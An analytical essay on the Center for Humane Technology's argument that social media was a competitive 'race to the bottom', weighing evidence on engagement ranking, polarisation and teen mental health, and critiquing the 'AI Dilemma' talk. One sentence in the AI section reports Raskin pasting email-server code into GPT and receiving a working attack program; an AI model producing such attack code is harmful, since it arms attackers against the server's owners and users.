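# From Social Media's "Race to the Bottom" to AI's "Race to Recklessness": The Center for Humane Technology's Argument and Its Effects

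## The Center for Humane Technology and its criticism of social media

The Center for Humane Technology (CHT) is a US nonprofit organisation concerned with how technology companies' incentives shape their products. Tristan Harris, Aza Raskin and Randima Fernando founded it in 2018. Its best-known argument is that social media companies competing for people's attention push one another towards designs that harm users and society, even when nobody at those companies wants that result. In March 2023 Harris and Raskin began to argue that competition between artificial intelligence (AI) companies repeats this pattern with higher stakes. By then, Harris had been making the argument about social media in one form or another for ten years.

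### From a slide deck to a Netflix film

Harris studied computer science at Stanford University and took classes at its Persuasive Technology Lab, where the psychologist B. J. Fogg taught students how software can change what people do. He then ran a start-up, Apture, whose software let readers of a news site highlight a phrase and learn more about it. In *Making Technology Less Manipulative*, a talk to Stanford students, Harris (2017) recalled that he had recruited his staff with the promise of helping people learn. But publishers such as The Economist bought the product because it kept readers on their pages longer. He came to think that most technology companies have the same gap between what their founders sincerely intend and the metric their customers pay for.

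Google bought Apture in 2011, and Harris went to work on Gmail. In 2013 he wrote a slide presentation for colleagues, "A Call to Minimize Distraction and Respect Users' Attention". The psychologist Paul Marsden later published its transcript in *Google’s Vision doc for digital wellbeing (deck and transcript)*. Harris described five human weaknesses that products exploit, including the pull of unpredictable rewards, which keeps people at slot machines, and the fear of missing something important. He said good intentions would not be enough, because successful products compete by exploiting these weaknesses and companies "can't remove them without sacrificing their success and growth". He called the result an arms race and a tragedy of the commons, in which people overuse a shared resource because each of them gains from using it.

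Harris expected Google to fire him. He said in the 2017 talk that he had sent the slides to about ten people, but the number is 50 in an interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2026). In both accounts, several hundred colleagues were soon viewing the slides at once. An executive then let him study the ethics of persuasion, and Harris chose the title "design ethicist".

His view of the remedy later changed. In the 2013 slides he was hopeful about Google, which set the notification standards on more than half of the world's mobile phones and earned most of its money by answering searches and letting people get on with their lives. By 2015 he was looking beyond the company. *An ethical attention economy* (Harris, 2015) proposed a certificate for software, modelled on organic food labels, that would measure "Time Well Spent" instead of time spent. He left Google in 2016 to work on an advocacy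 group called Time Well Spent. According to a biography of Harris at the Institute for New Economic Thinking, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, adopted the phrase in 2018. But in a podcast conversation from about that time, Civilization Emerging's *How Social Media and Ai Hijack Your Brain*, Harris said that Facebook still treated the number of daily active users as its most important measure.

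CHT grew out of this movement, according to its *About Us* page. Raskin, its second public voice and the son of Jef Raskin, who started Apple's Macintosh project, is an interface designer. He invented infinite scroll, the feed that never ends, in 2006, according to StationLM's *AI Expert Warns*, an index to a 2026 interview with Harris. Since 2017 he has also worked on the Earth Species Project, which tries to decode animal communication with AI, so he came to the AI debate as a user and enthusiast as well as a critic.

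On 25 June 2019 Harris testified at the Senate Commerce Committee's *Optimizing for Engagement* (2019) hearing, where Maggie Stanphill, a Google director of user experience, also testified. In his written testimony he said he had failed to change Google from the inside because "companies don't have the right incentive to change". He used the term "human downgrading" for shortened attention spans, teenage depression, political polarisation and the spread of conspiracy theories, and attributed them all to the competition for attention. How much of this social media caused is disputed. He asked for fiduciary law that would oblige platforms to act in their users' interest, as lawyers must act in their clients', because platforms know far more about their users than users know about them. As a precedent, he cited the children's television presenter Fred Rogers, who had warned the same committee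 fifty years earlier about a race to the bottom in television violence. Senators had responded by funding public television.

Jeff Orlowski's film *The Social Dilemma*, which Netflix released in 2020, brought the argument to a mass audience, with Harris as its main interviewee. An interviewer at Goldman Sachs later summed up its message to Harris by saying that human willpower cannot compete with the most sophisticated AI on the planet. When the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak introduced Harris and Raskin at their 2023 talk on AI, he said the film had reached 100 million people in 190 countries. That figure may be too high, since it comes from a friendly introduction, but few critics of technology have had an audience close to that size.

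### How the attention economy works

An attention economy is a market in which companies earn money by capturing people's attention and selling it. Facebook and YouTube are free for most users and charge advertisers. The longer a user stays, the more ads the company can show them and the more it learns about which ones they respond to. Harris told PBS News Hour in January 2017 that companies that rely on advertising "make more money the more time people spend".

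Revenue is too remote from an engineer's daily work to guide it, so managers ask their teams to raise engagement, which is measured user activity such as clicks, viewing time, replies and return visits. Designers then test how features affect engagement. In an A/B test, they show one group of users a blue button and a similar group a green one, and keep the button that gets more responses. A follower count on a profile page easily does well in these tests because people come back to see whether it has grown. This process can produce compulsive features without anyone intending it. Harris told PBS that no one on the Gmail team ever asked how to addict people to email, but they did ask whether a phone should buzz for every message, and the decision reached a billion people.

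The last step is the ranking algorithm, the software that decides what each person sees first. A platform has millions of items but can show only a few at a time. The software uses a person's past behaviour to estimate how each item would perform, puts the item with the highest estimate on top, and uses the person's response to refine its next estimate. If the software predicts that someone will watch an alarming video for nine minutes and a calm one for four, and its target is viewing time, it puts the alarming video first, regardless of whether the viewer will be glad to have watched it. Harris told the Senate that recommendations drove 70% of YouTube's traffic, a figure he took from the company's chief product officer, Neal Mohan.

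Companies respond that they give people what they want. Daniel Schmachtenberger, the host of the Civilization Emerging conversation, played a Facebook employee and argued to Harris that when someone regularly searches for cute animals, the company is only helping by finding more of them. Harris replied with a story about a man who says he wants to go to the gym. Each time he says so, someone puts a box of doughnuts in front of him and, when he eats them, concludes that he really wanted doughnuts. The story shows that what people click on can differ from what they want on reflection. It doesn't show how often that happens on a real platform, and a critic could fairly say that many people open YouTube wanting the very videos that Harris compares to doughnuts.

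### What makes it a race to the bottom

Harris calls the competition between companies "the race to the bottom of the brain stem". The phrase appeared in *The Binge Breaker*, a profile of him in the November 2016 issue of The Atlantic, and he used it on PBS News Hour a few weeks into 2017. The brain stem regulates breathing and arousal, and here it stands for impulse as opposed to reflection. On this account, platforms compete to trigger ever more basic impulses.

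Harris's usual example comes from his April 2017 TED talk, *How a handful of tech companies control billions of minds every day*. YouTube starts autoplaying the next video and gains some viewing time. Netflix loses share, so it does the same with the next episode. Facebook, now losing to both, autoplays newsfeed videos before anyone clicks on them. Harris presented this as a simplified story and did not document who copied whom, but its logic is clear enough to express in numbers.

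A race to the bottom is a competition in which each rival gains by lowering a standard, though all of them, or the public, would be better off if none did. Suppose two platforms, A and B, each choose either a restrained design, which lets people stop when they mean to, or an aggressive one, which is built to keep them on the platform. In each cell below, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's. The numbers are invented, and only their order matters.

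| | B is restrained | B is aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| **A is restrained** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A is aggressive** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B is restrained, A gets 3 by also showing restraint and 4 by taking some of B's users' time. If B is aggressive, A gets 1 by holding back and 2 by joining in. A therefore does better by being aggressive, whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both end up with 2 when both could have had 3. The lost point can be thought of as what each spends on new features and loses by annoying users. The extra viewing time that was meant to make up for this loss cancels out, because the day has only so many hours. Game theorists call this structure a prisoner's dilemma.

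Neither platform can leave the bottom right cell on its own, because whichever moves first drops from 2 to 1. A Stanford student asked Harris how one would persuade Snapchat to remove "streaks", its count of the consecutive days on which two friends have exchanged messages. Harris answered that one could not, and that one has to "go up a level", to the makers of phones and operating systems or to governments, who can change the terms for every app at once. The table supports his answer, since a fine of any amount greater than 1 for aggressive design would make restraint the better choice whatever the rival does.

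He did not mention that repeated competition can also offer a way out. Companies meet in the same market year after year, and a platform that breaks a mutual understanding gains 1 once, then loses 1 in every later round if its rival also becomes aggressive and stays that way. Restraint is then at least as good a choice as long as a payoff in the next round counts for at least half as much as the same payoff now. But this only works if rivals can see each other's conduct, and ranking algorithms are mostly hidden. A newcomer can also disrupt such an understanding, as TikTok might have done to any among the American platforms.

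The table does not include harm to users. If each aggressive platform does them harm worth 5 on the same scale, then when both are aggressive, users lose 10 and the companies together lose 2 compared with mutual restraint. Even if the harm from each platform were 50, or zero, neither company would have any reason to choose differently. Economists call harm that falls on people other than those who decide an externality. In the Stanford talk, Harris compared it to the smoke from coal, which well-meaning people burned for energy long before anyone calculated the damage.

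Aggressive design can harm the public without harming the companies. If it increases the total time people spend on screens, for example, the payoffs in the bottom right cell could become 3.5 each. Both companies would still choose aggression, but they would now do better than if both had held back, and only the public would be better off without it. Executives should welcome a rule that binds everyone when the competition hurts their companies, but they will lobby against it when their companies benefit.

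Ordinary competition can have the same payoffs. Two shops that undercut each other's prices may also see their payoffs fall from 3 to 2, but nobody calls that a tragedy, because their customers pay less. A price war differs from a race to the bottom in how it affects people other than the competitors, so calling something a race to the bottom implies that a standard has fallen and that someone is worse off for it.

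In an arms race, rivals build up strength to offset one another's. If two platforms each hire a thousand more engineers to improve their recommendations and their market shares don't change, they have wasted money but haven't necessarily lowered any standard. In a race to the bottom, they reach the same result by lowering standards, for example by dropping protections for children. Harris uses the two terms almost interchangeably.

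Greed can drive a company even without competitors, whereas a company that was only keeping up with its rivals could relax if they disappeared. Harris has not always kept these explanations apart. He told KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, that companies whose share price depends on attention "just have to do whatever it takes to get attention", which could also be true of a monopoly. On the TED stage, when the host, Chris Anderson, suggested that Harris was describing a system with unintended consequences and not evil people, Harris agreed and named "the classic race to the bottom". His Senate testimony combines both ideas in one sentence, citing a limited supply of attention and an advertising model that always requires more. If the advertising model is enough to produce the harm, an agreement among rivals will not cure it, and the way the companies earn their money has to change.

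### The wider theory of races

CHT's later move from social media to AI drew on a more general theory, and much of its vocabulary came from Schmachtenberger, a founding member of the Consilience Project, which promotes new forms of collective intelligence and governance. CHT introduced him as "a friend and mentor" of Harris in its podcast episode *A Problem Well-Stated Is Half-Solved with Daniel Schmachtenberger* (2021). In the episode, he discusses what he calls generator functions of existential risk, the underlying forces that produce many separate dangers to civilisation. One is rivalry, which appears in arms races and tragedies of the commons. Another is the consumption of whatever a society depends on, from the biosphere to people's attention. The third is exponential technology, by which he means technology that makes ever better versions of itself. He holds that any civilisation that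 fails to deal with all three will destroy itself.

That claim goes far beyond what the payoff table shows. Two platforms stuck with a payoff of 2 each are in a poor but stable position, and they could stay there for decades. A bad equilibrium leads to ruin only if each round is played with more powerful tools than the last, and in Schmachtenberger's scheme exponential technology provides those tools.

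He should not be credited with the idea of the race itself, since Harris's 2013 slides include both the arms race and the commons. In the Civilization Emerging recording, the lessons Harris said he had taken from their conversations were mainly about the loss of a shared picture of reality, which he had come to think more dangerous than addiction or lost time. Harris probably also got from him the more general idea that attention is one case of a pattern any powerful technology could repeat. Raskin was using the term "generator functions" when he and Harris presented their case about AI in 2023.

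Long before that, Harris had used fears about AI to make social media look like a more serious problem. In 2017 he told the Stanford students that researchers who feared a future runaway AI had overlooked the one already in operation, the newsfeed. In the TED talk he suggested that people might fix the newsfeed instead of worrying about hypothetical future AIs. He said in the interview from The Singju Post that this changed after a series of calls in January 2023 from people inside the major AI laboratories. They told him that the arms race between their employers was out of control, and asked him to use his connections in Washington to warn people about what was coming.

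## Was social media a race to the bottom?

CHT makes three claims about social media: that platforms optimise for engagement, that competition forced them to, and that this caused addiction, polarisation, damage to children's mental health and the breakdown of democratic debate. Each could be true without the others. Rivals could copy one another's worst features, for example, without changing anybody's politics. Harris and Raskin present social media as a race whose outcome people have already seen, so their use of it as a precedent for AI depends on all three claims.

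### What engagement ranking selects

The claim about optimisation is the easiest to check, since the companies barely deny it. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) describes how, in April 2023, Twitter (now X) ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including whether a user would reply or linger on a tweet for two minutes. Harris's doughnut story implies that such ranking gives people things they would reject on reflection. That is harder to show, because a person who follows angry accounts will see angry posts under any ranking. Studies of YouTube also found that viewers often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, rather than being led there step by step by its recommendations, as many people had suspected.

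Milli and colleagues designed their study to separate the algorithm's choices from the users' own. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users and had them install a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the algorithm had picked for each person. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. They showed people both sets in random order and asked what emotions each author was expressing, how the tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

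The researchers measured differences in standard deviations, a unit based on how much the tweets in the chronological set vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a moderate one. The tweets the algorithm picked expressed more anger (0.47) and were more partisan and more hostile to the other political side (0.24 each). Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75. Reading the algorithm's picks also made people feel worse about their political opponents (0.17) and slightly better about their own side (0.08).

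Harris's account holds for political tweets but not for the rest. People wanted the political tweets the algorithm selected less than those in the chronological feed (0.18), but they rated its selection as a whole slightly higher (0.06). Twitter's internal tests had shown that the algorithm keeps people on the platform longer, so for political content there is a gap, though not a large one, between what holds people's attention and what they say they want.

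Milli and colleagues then sorted the same tweets by the users' own ratings. The new feeds were less angry and less partisan, but mainly because they contained fewer tweets from the other side. Attacks on the reader's opponents stayed about as common as before. A platform that served people's stated wishes, as Harris has long asked, might therefore give them a calmer but more one-sided feed. The pool of about twenty tweets per person was too small to settle this, and participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general.

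### Whether competition forced the platforms

Companies can answer that nobody makes people open the app. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues tested that answer in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025), and they explain the results for policymakers in *Product market traps in social media* (2026). They asked more than 1,000 American college students how much they would need to be paid to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. To give students a reason to answer honestly, the researchers told them that they would later draw an amount at random and offer it only to those whose answers showed that they would accept it. They also asked how much the students would accept, or pay, to leave if others at their university left too.

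| Who leaves for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| The user alone | user needs $55 | user needs $47 |
| The user, and some of the other participants | user needs $39 | user needs $37 |
| All participants on campus (average among users) | user would pay $24 | user would pay $6 |
| All participants on campus (average including non-users) | student would pay $43 | student would pay $9 |

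In a study by Bursztyn and colleagues, the average TikTok user wanted $55 to quit while others stayed, but would have paid $24 for everyone to quit together. As more of a student's friends join a platform, staying off it means missing more news and invitations, until joining seems less bad than staying off. The researchers call this a product market trap, in which people use a product they wish didn't exist. Among users who wished their platform didn't exist, 76% on Instagram and 40% on TikTok said they stayed mainly for fear of missing out. The researchers also asked about a maps app for comparison, and only 5% of students wanted a world without it.

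The shares depend on the question. Of the TikTok users, 60% put a negative value on the app's presence on campus, but only 33% said they would prefer a world without it. Among Instagram users, the shares were 46% and 57%. The participants were students aged 18 or over, and some of the researchers have founded a company, Nomo, that organises collective breaks from social media. Still, the participants' switch from demanding money to offering it is hard to dismiss. It seriously weakens the argument that people must benefit from a platform because they use it so much.

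But this trap holds users, whereas CHT's race is between companies. A single platform with no rivals could create the same trap. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that a company can raise demand by making life worse for people who stay away, as TikTok does by hiding comments from people without an account and X does by blocking full threads. They doubt that dividing the market among more platforms would help.

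Some critics go further and blame too little competition for the harm. Dina Srinivasan argued in *The Antitrust Case Against Facebook* (2019) that Facebook promised its early users privacy because it had to win them from MySpace and other networks, and that it extended its surveillance of users once those rivals had faded. She was writing about privacy, but the same reasoning applies to engagement, because a dominant company can lower its standards when its users have nowhere else to go. Facebook was also able to give up some engagement when it chose to. In early 2018 Zuckerberg told investors that showing fewer viral videos had cut time spent on Facebook by about 50 million hours a day, and the company remained extremely profitable.

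The years after 2018 fit CHT's account better. TikTok won a large share of young people's time with an endless feed of short videos, and in 2020 Instagram and YouTube copied the format by launching Reels and Shorts. In November 2025 federal judge James Boasberg rejected the US government's claim that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, held an illegal monopoly. He did so largely because TikTok and YouTube competed with Meta for users' time.

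In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion over ten years to end claims by 47 states over teenage addiction to its platforms, according to Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). A federal judge quickly approved the deal, Law360 reported. The settlement offers a rare look at how a platform treats restraint when its rivals have not agreed to it. Meta accepted many limits regardless of what its rivals do, including a daily time cap for young users, a block from midnight to 6 a.m. and an end to push notifications during school hours. But it agreed to tighten the daily limit only if TikTok and YouTube adopt comparable measures, News From The States reported. About $5.3 billion of the payment also depends on those two companies adopting similar limits and making matching payments. Meta told them "we cannot do it alone" in an open letter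 quoted in IAPP's *Meta, US attorneys general reach multibillion dollar settlement*.

A company in the previous section's payoff example should behave this way, because it would want a rule that binds everyone. Meta's letter is only weak evidence for that explanation, though, because the company has other reasons to write it. Its rivals would lose users and money under the limits, and if they refuse, Meta keeps the $5.3 billion. The limits Meta accepted unconditionally count against the strong form of CHT's claim, because Meta could adopt a good deal of restraint alone once lawsuits had made aggressive design expensive enough.

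So competition pushed platforms towards more engaging designs, probably most strongly after TikTok arrived. But nobody has shown that it left them no choice, and competition doesn't explain Facebook's conduct while it dominated social networking.

### Polarisation and democracy

The largest tests of social media's political effects took place on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election, when Meta let academics change the feeds of consenting users. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) tested a chronological feed on a random group of users for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms, which supports the claim that ranking raises engagement. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil language but more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. The study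 detected no change in their political attitudes or their dislike of the other party. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reduced what users saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third and also found no measurable effect on attitudes.

These results contradict the simple claim that an algorithm radicalises people and a better one would undo the damage, but they don't show that social media as a whole is harmless. As Milli and colleagues note, changing one person's feed cannot show how ranking affects what everyone else writes. If politicians and newspapers have learned that angry posts spread further, a user with a chronological feed will still see those posts. Three months may also be too short to reverse habits that formed over a decade. Bagchi and colleagues, in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation,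 but do they?* (2024), added that Facebook had introduced emergency measures against misinformation during the study, so the ordinary feed in the comparison contained less of it than usual.

Later experiments did find effects. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment run on X without the platform's cooperation. During the 2024 presidential campaign, 1,256 users installed a browser extension that used a language model to identify posts expressing partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes. For ten days, the extension moved these posts down the feed for some users and up for others. Feelings towards the other party became about two points warmer in the first group and about two points colder in the second, on a scale of 100. The researchers wrote that a change of this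 size normally takes about three years in the United States, but nobody knows whether the effect lasts.

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned almost 5,000 users to a chronological or an algorithmic feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved towards conservative positions on several current issues. Those who switched the other way did not move back, perhaps because they kept following accounts the algorithm had shown them. This might help explain the null results from 2020, when researchers took the algorithm away from people who had used it for years. Even in the X experiment, though, dislike of the other party did not change significantly.

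The experiments changed different things. A chronological feed removes some hostile posts but adds other political material, so its effects can cancel out, while Piccardi and colleagues altered only the hostile posts. Together, the experiments suggest that a feed's content can slightly influence political feeling, at least for a while. They do not show that ranking for engagement explains why Americans dislike each other's parties so much more than they did in 1980. *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization* (Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2020) found that over four decades such dislike fell in six of twelve wealthy democracies, although people in those six use the same platforms.

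"Democratic breakdown" is even harder to test, because nobody can randomly assign platforms to countries. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media and democracy* (Lorenz-Spreen, Oswald and colleagues, 2023) covered almost 500 studies. Many linked digital media to lower trust in institutions and growing populism, and many also found a link to higher political participation. The harmful associations were clearer in established democracies, while the beneficial ones were clearer in autocracies and emerging democracies. Harris may be right about the countries he knows best, but his account leaves out the benefits and treats associations as proof of causation.

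### Addiction and teenage mental health

The evidence is stronger for compulsive use. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song paid people to use social media less for a few weeks and found that they kept using it less after the payments stopped, which suggests a habit. Many participants also set limits on their future use when given the option, although they could simply have used their phones less. The researchers estimated that self-control problems account for 31% of social media use. This falls short of clinical addiction, but it is close to what Harris described in his 2013 slides.

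Researchers disagree much more about teenagers. Depression among American adolescents more than doubled in the decade after 2010. Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist, argued in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that smartphones and social media were a major cause. Candice Odgers, a psychologist who studies adolescents, replied in her review *The great rewiring* (2024) that hundreds of researchers had looked for the large effects he described and found small and mixed ones. She wrote that studies following young people over time suggest that those who already have mental health problems use social media more, or use it differently.

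The dispute is partly about averages. Orben and Przybylski (2019), in *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use*, analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that technology use explained at most 0.4% of the differences in their well-being. Twenge, Haidt and colleagues (2020) replied in *Underestimating digital media harm* that this average combines girls with boys and social media with television, and that the association is much larger for girls who use social media heavily. A correlation of any size doesn't show whether the unhappiness or the social media use came first.

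Some of the best causal evidence comes from Facebook's gradual opening to American colleges between 2004 and 2006. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) compared students at colleges that already had Facebook with students at colleges that were still waiting for it. Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, and the economists thought the likely reason was that students compared themselves unfavourably with one another. This supports Haidt more than Odgers. But it gives little support to CHT's theory of the cause, because for most of that period Facebook had no central news feed, and so no feed that ranked posts for engagement. If the harm comes from seeing other people's lives, a less aggressive algorithm may not help much.

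The product market trap complicates both positions. A teenager who quits while her friends stay loses her place in the group, so an experiment in which individuals quit can miss a benefit that would appear if the whole class left. Haidt makes this point when he argues for collective rules such as phone-free schools. He may be right, but these experiments can't show whether a whole group would benefit from quitting. In *Social Media and Adolescent Health* (2023), a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine concluded that the research did not show that social media was changing adolescents' health across the population, but still recommended safer design.

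### The verdicts of 2026

On 25 March 2026 a jury in Los Angeles found that negligence by Meta and YouTube had been a substantial factor in harming a young woman, Kaley, who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. It awarded her $3 million and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). US law shields platforms from liability for what their users post, so her lawyers focused on design features such as autoplay. The judge refused a new trial in June, and both companies appealed in July.

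A day before that verdict, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million on a different legal theory. The state had sued under its consumer protection law, and the jury found that Meta had misrepresented the safety of its platforms (MediaPost, *Meta Found Liable For Violating New Mexico Consumer Protection Law*, 2026). In August the judge added $567 million after ruling that Meta was a public nuisance, a term for conduct that harms a community at large (Moon, *Court orders Meta to pay an additional $567 million in New Mexico*, 2026). He also ordered the company to reduce addictive features and cap the hours that people under 17 can spend on its platforms. Meta said it would appeal (Associated Press, *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review*, 2026). A $25 billion order followed in October, but it doesn't support the case about addictive design because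 it concerned deception about privacy and content moderation on Facebook (Associated Press, *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*, 2026).

Since then the companies have mostly avoided juries. In May all four defendants (Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap) settled the first federal test case by a school district, and the next is due in January 2027, according to the Tech Oversight Project (2026), a campaign group. They also settled, on confidential terms, with two teenagers whose joint trial was about to open in Los Angeles in November. *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?* (Bansal, 2026) cites experts who say the companies doubt their chances with juries. Even if that is why the companies settled, the settlements do not establish that their products caused harm.

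The two March verdicts give Harris and Raskin's argument some support. The Los Angeles jury decided that design had more likely than not contributed to one person's suffering, which is compatible with a small average effect across millions of teenagers. The New Mexico jury decided a case about deception as well as harm. Neither jury had to rule on polarisation or democracy. The negligence verdict is also in some tension with the claim that competition forced the platforms to act as they did. A company is negligent only if a reasonably careful one would have acted differently, so Kaley's lawyers had to persuade the jury that Meta and YouTube could have made other choices.

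Of CHT's three claims, only the one about engagement is well supported without qualification. The claim about competition is plausible if "forced" means pressure that a rich company could partly resist, and the evidence for it is good for the years after TikTok's rise. CHT went furthest beyond the evidence in its claim about harm. In his Senate testimony, Harris attributed many problems to one cause, but the evidence ranges from fairly good for compulsive use to thin for the decline of democracy.

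## The argument of "The AI Dilemma" and the New York Times essay

Harris and Raskin used all three claims about social media in their argument about AI. After the calls from laboratory staff in January 2023, they interviewed about a hundred people involved in AI and condensed what they heard into a slide presentation, "The AI Dilemma". On the podcast The Great Simplification (2026), Harris recalled that they showed it in New York, Washington and San Francisco to their most senior contacts, including journalists and national security officials from the White House.

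The version of the talk that spread online was recorded in San Francisco on 9 March 2023. In its description of the video, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Center for Humane Technology (CHT) called the event a private gathering of "leading technologists and decision-makers". Five days later OpenAI released GPT-4, which Fortune (2023) described as far more capable than ChatGPT. Harris gave the competition its best-known name, the "race to recklessness", in an NBC interview that month, *AI 'race to recklessness' could have dire consequences*. On 24 March, Harari, Harris and Raskin (2023) made the case again in a New York Times essay, *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*. Yuval Noah Harari is a historian and the author of the bestseller *Sapiens*.

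### What the speakers wanted

CHT wanted to close the gap between what the public hears in "splashy CEO presentations" and what people inside the laboratories say about the risks, according to the podcast page for the talk, Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Dilemma* (2023). In the talk, which The Singju Post has transcribed, Harris said that he and Raskin did not have the answers and wanted to create "a shared frame of reference". Their one request was to slow the public release of large language models (software that learns from huge amounts of text to produce more of it) while research went on.

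Raskin described the scenario that he said worries AI researchers most, in which an AI becomes smarter than people, begins to improve itself and carries out someone's wish in a disastrous way. He called this "a significant and real concern" but said it was not the subject of the talk. Yet Harris had opened with a survey figure on the chance that humans go extinct because they fail to control AI, and he returned to it near the end. They therefore used a figure about losing control of AI to support an argument about other dangers.

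### Three rules and two contacts

Raskin introduced "three rules of technology". The first is that whoever invents a technology uncovers a new class of responsibilities. For example, he said, nobody needed a legal right to privacy until mass-produced cameras came on the market, and the lawyer Louis Brandeis then had to invent one almost from scratch. The second rule is that a technology that confers power starts a race. The third is that the race ends in tragedy if the competitors do not coordinate, because none of them can stop it alone. Raskin said this was what *The Social Dilemma* had really been about.

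Harris then described social media as humanity's "first contact" with AI. When people scroll through TikTok, he said, they activate a supercomputer that predicts what will keep them scrolling. That fairly simple technology was enough to cause addiction, shortened attention spans, polarisation and the breakdown of democracy, although no one had intended any of it. "Humanity lost" in this first contact, and the second is with generative AI, which produces its own text, images and sound. Raskin called the two kinds "curation AI" and "creation AI".

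Harris described social media and AI in the same three layers. With social media, people first saw benefits, such as a voice for everyone and customers for small businesses. Then they noticed problems, such as disinformation and addiction. The race for attention, which he called an "engagement monster", was behind these problems. With AI, the benefits are efficiency and scientific discovery, the visible problems include bias and lost jobs, and the monster is a set of growing capabilities that companies are rushing to deploy. Raskin warned that tackling the visible problems one at a time would be "playing whack-a-mole".

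Raskin and Harris spent much of the hour on demonstrations. Raskin explained that the transformer, a design invented in 2017, lets researchers treat images, sound, brain scans and DNA as kinds of language, so an advance in one field quickly helps the others. He and Harris described software that reconstructs what people are looking at from their brain scans, software that locates people in a room from wifi signals, and a system that imitates a voice from a three-second sample. Raskin had also pasted code from an email server into GPT and received a working program to attack the server. Several of these examples illustrate the first rule. For instance, no law protects the privacy of people's thoughts, because until now nobody could read them.

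The last part of the argument is about entanglement. Harris said social media had taken parts of society "hostage" before anyone acted. Teenagers without an Instagram or Snapchat account lose touch with their friends, journalists need Twitter to reach readers, and politicians campaign through the platforms. He believed this dependence was why nobody had been able to repair the damage, and he wanted to deal with AI "before it becomes entangled in our society".

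### The argument as premises

Neither speaker set out the argument formally. It can be reconstructed as seven premises.

| | Premise | Does it rest on social media? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A new technology creates responsibilities that existing law does not cover. | No. The history of cameras and privacy is enough. |
| 2 | If the technology confers power, rivals race to use it. | No. Military history offers many examples. |
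| 3 | If the rivals do not coordinate, the race ends in tragedy. | Mostly. Social media is the main example in the talk. |
| 4 | AI that ranked feeds was simple, yet the race to use it did great harm. | Yes, entirely. |
| 5 | Society could not undo the harm because it had come to depend on the platforms. | Yes, entirely. |
| 6 | Generative AI is far more powerful, and companies are racing to release it. | No. The demonstrations and product launches support it. |
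| 7 | Society does not yet depend on generative AI. | No. This was an observation about March 2023. |

"The AI Dilemma" and the New York Times essay conclude that companies and governments should agree to slow the release of generative AI now, because otherwise it will do more harm than social media did, and that harm will be just as hard to undo.

Even without the social media precedent, AI is powerful, companies are in a hurry and the law is behind. Those are reasons to be careful, but they do not show that tragedy follows. Harris spent less than a minute on a separate argument that would fill this gap. He said that drug and aircraft makers must test their products before the public uses them, so the makers of AI, who do not know everything their models can do, should have to show that those models are safe. This argument does not depend on a race or on any view about Facebook, and it is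 harder to attack than the argument from precedent. However, it does not establish urgency, since only the premises about entanglement imply that a mistake made now would be permanent.

### Does losing once mean losing again?

The claim that humanity lost goes further than the evidence on social media. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of technology panics, objected in Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You* that the talk presents causation as fact and leaves out every other influence on society. In the essay, Harari and colleagues wrote that feeds had "unraveled democracy" and that Americans can no longer agree on who won elections. They linked to a poll on Republicans' doubts about the 2020 result, which documents the disagreement but does not show that an algorithm caused it.

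Even if humanity did lose, a single case is weak evidence about the next one. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed that if something has happened *s* times in *n* trials and nothing else is known, the chance that it will happen next time is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Harris and Raskin counted one contact, and one loss in one contact gives a 2/3 chance of losing the next. If the record instead contains five powerful technologies, and people handled four of them tolerably, the chance would be 2/7, so the result depends heavily on which cases one counts.

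They could do so because they classed the software behind news feeds as AI. *Clowns to the Left, Jokers to the Right*, in the newsletter The Connector, mocked the change of name: "algorithms—excuse me, the new word is AI". The label is fair, since the software learns from data, and Harris had already used it in 2017. But spam filters and search engines also learn from data and were in use before Facebook had a ranked feed, and few people would call spam filters a defeat for humanity.

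Social media is a stronger precedent for AI if the cause of its harms is still present. Harris argued that it is, because no one has fixed social media's "misalignment", by which he meant the gap between what the software maximises and what is good for people. But he also mentioned a difference that weakens his case. Feeds did harm by optimising for one thing, engagement, whereas the new AI is "not even optimizing for anything particularly". Most of the harms he listed, such as scams, cyberweapons and propaganda written for one reader, come from people misusing AI's general abilities. A better ranking algorithm at Facebook would not stop a fraudster from cloning a child's voice. Companion chatbots are an exception, because their makers do compete for users' time.

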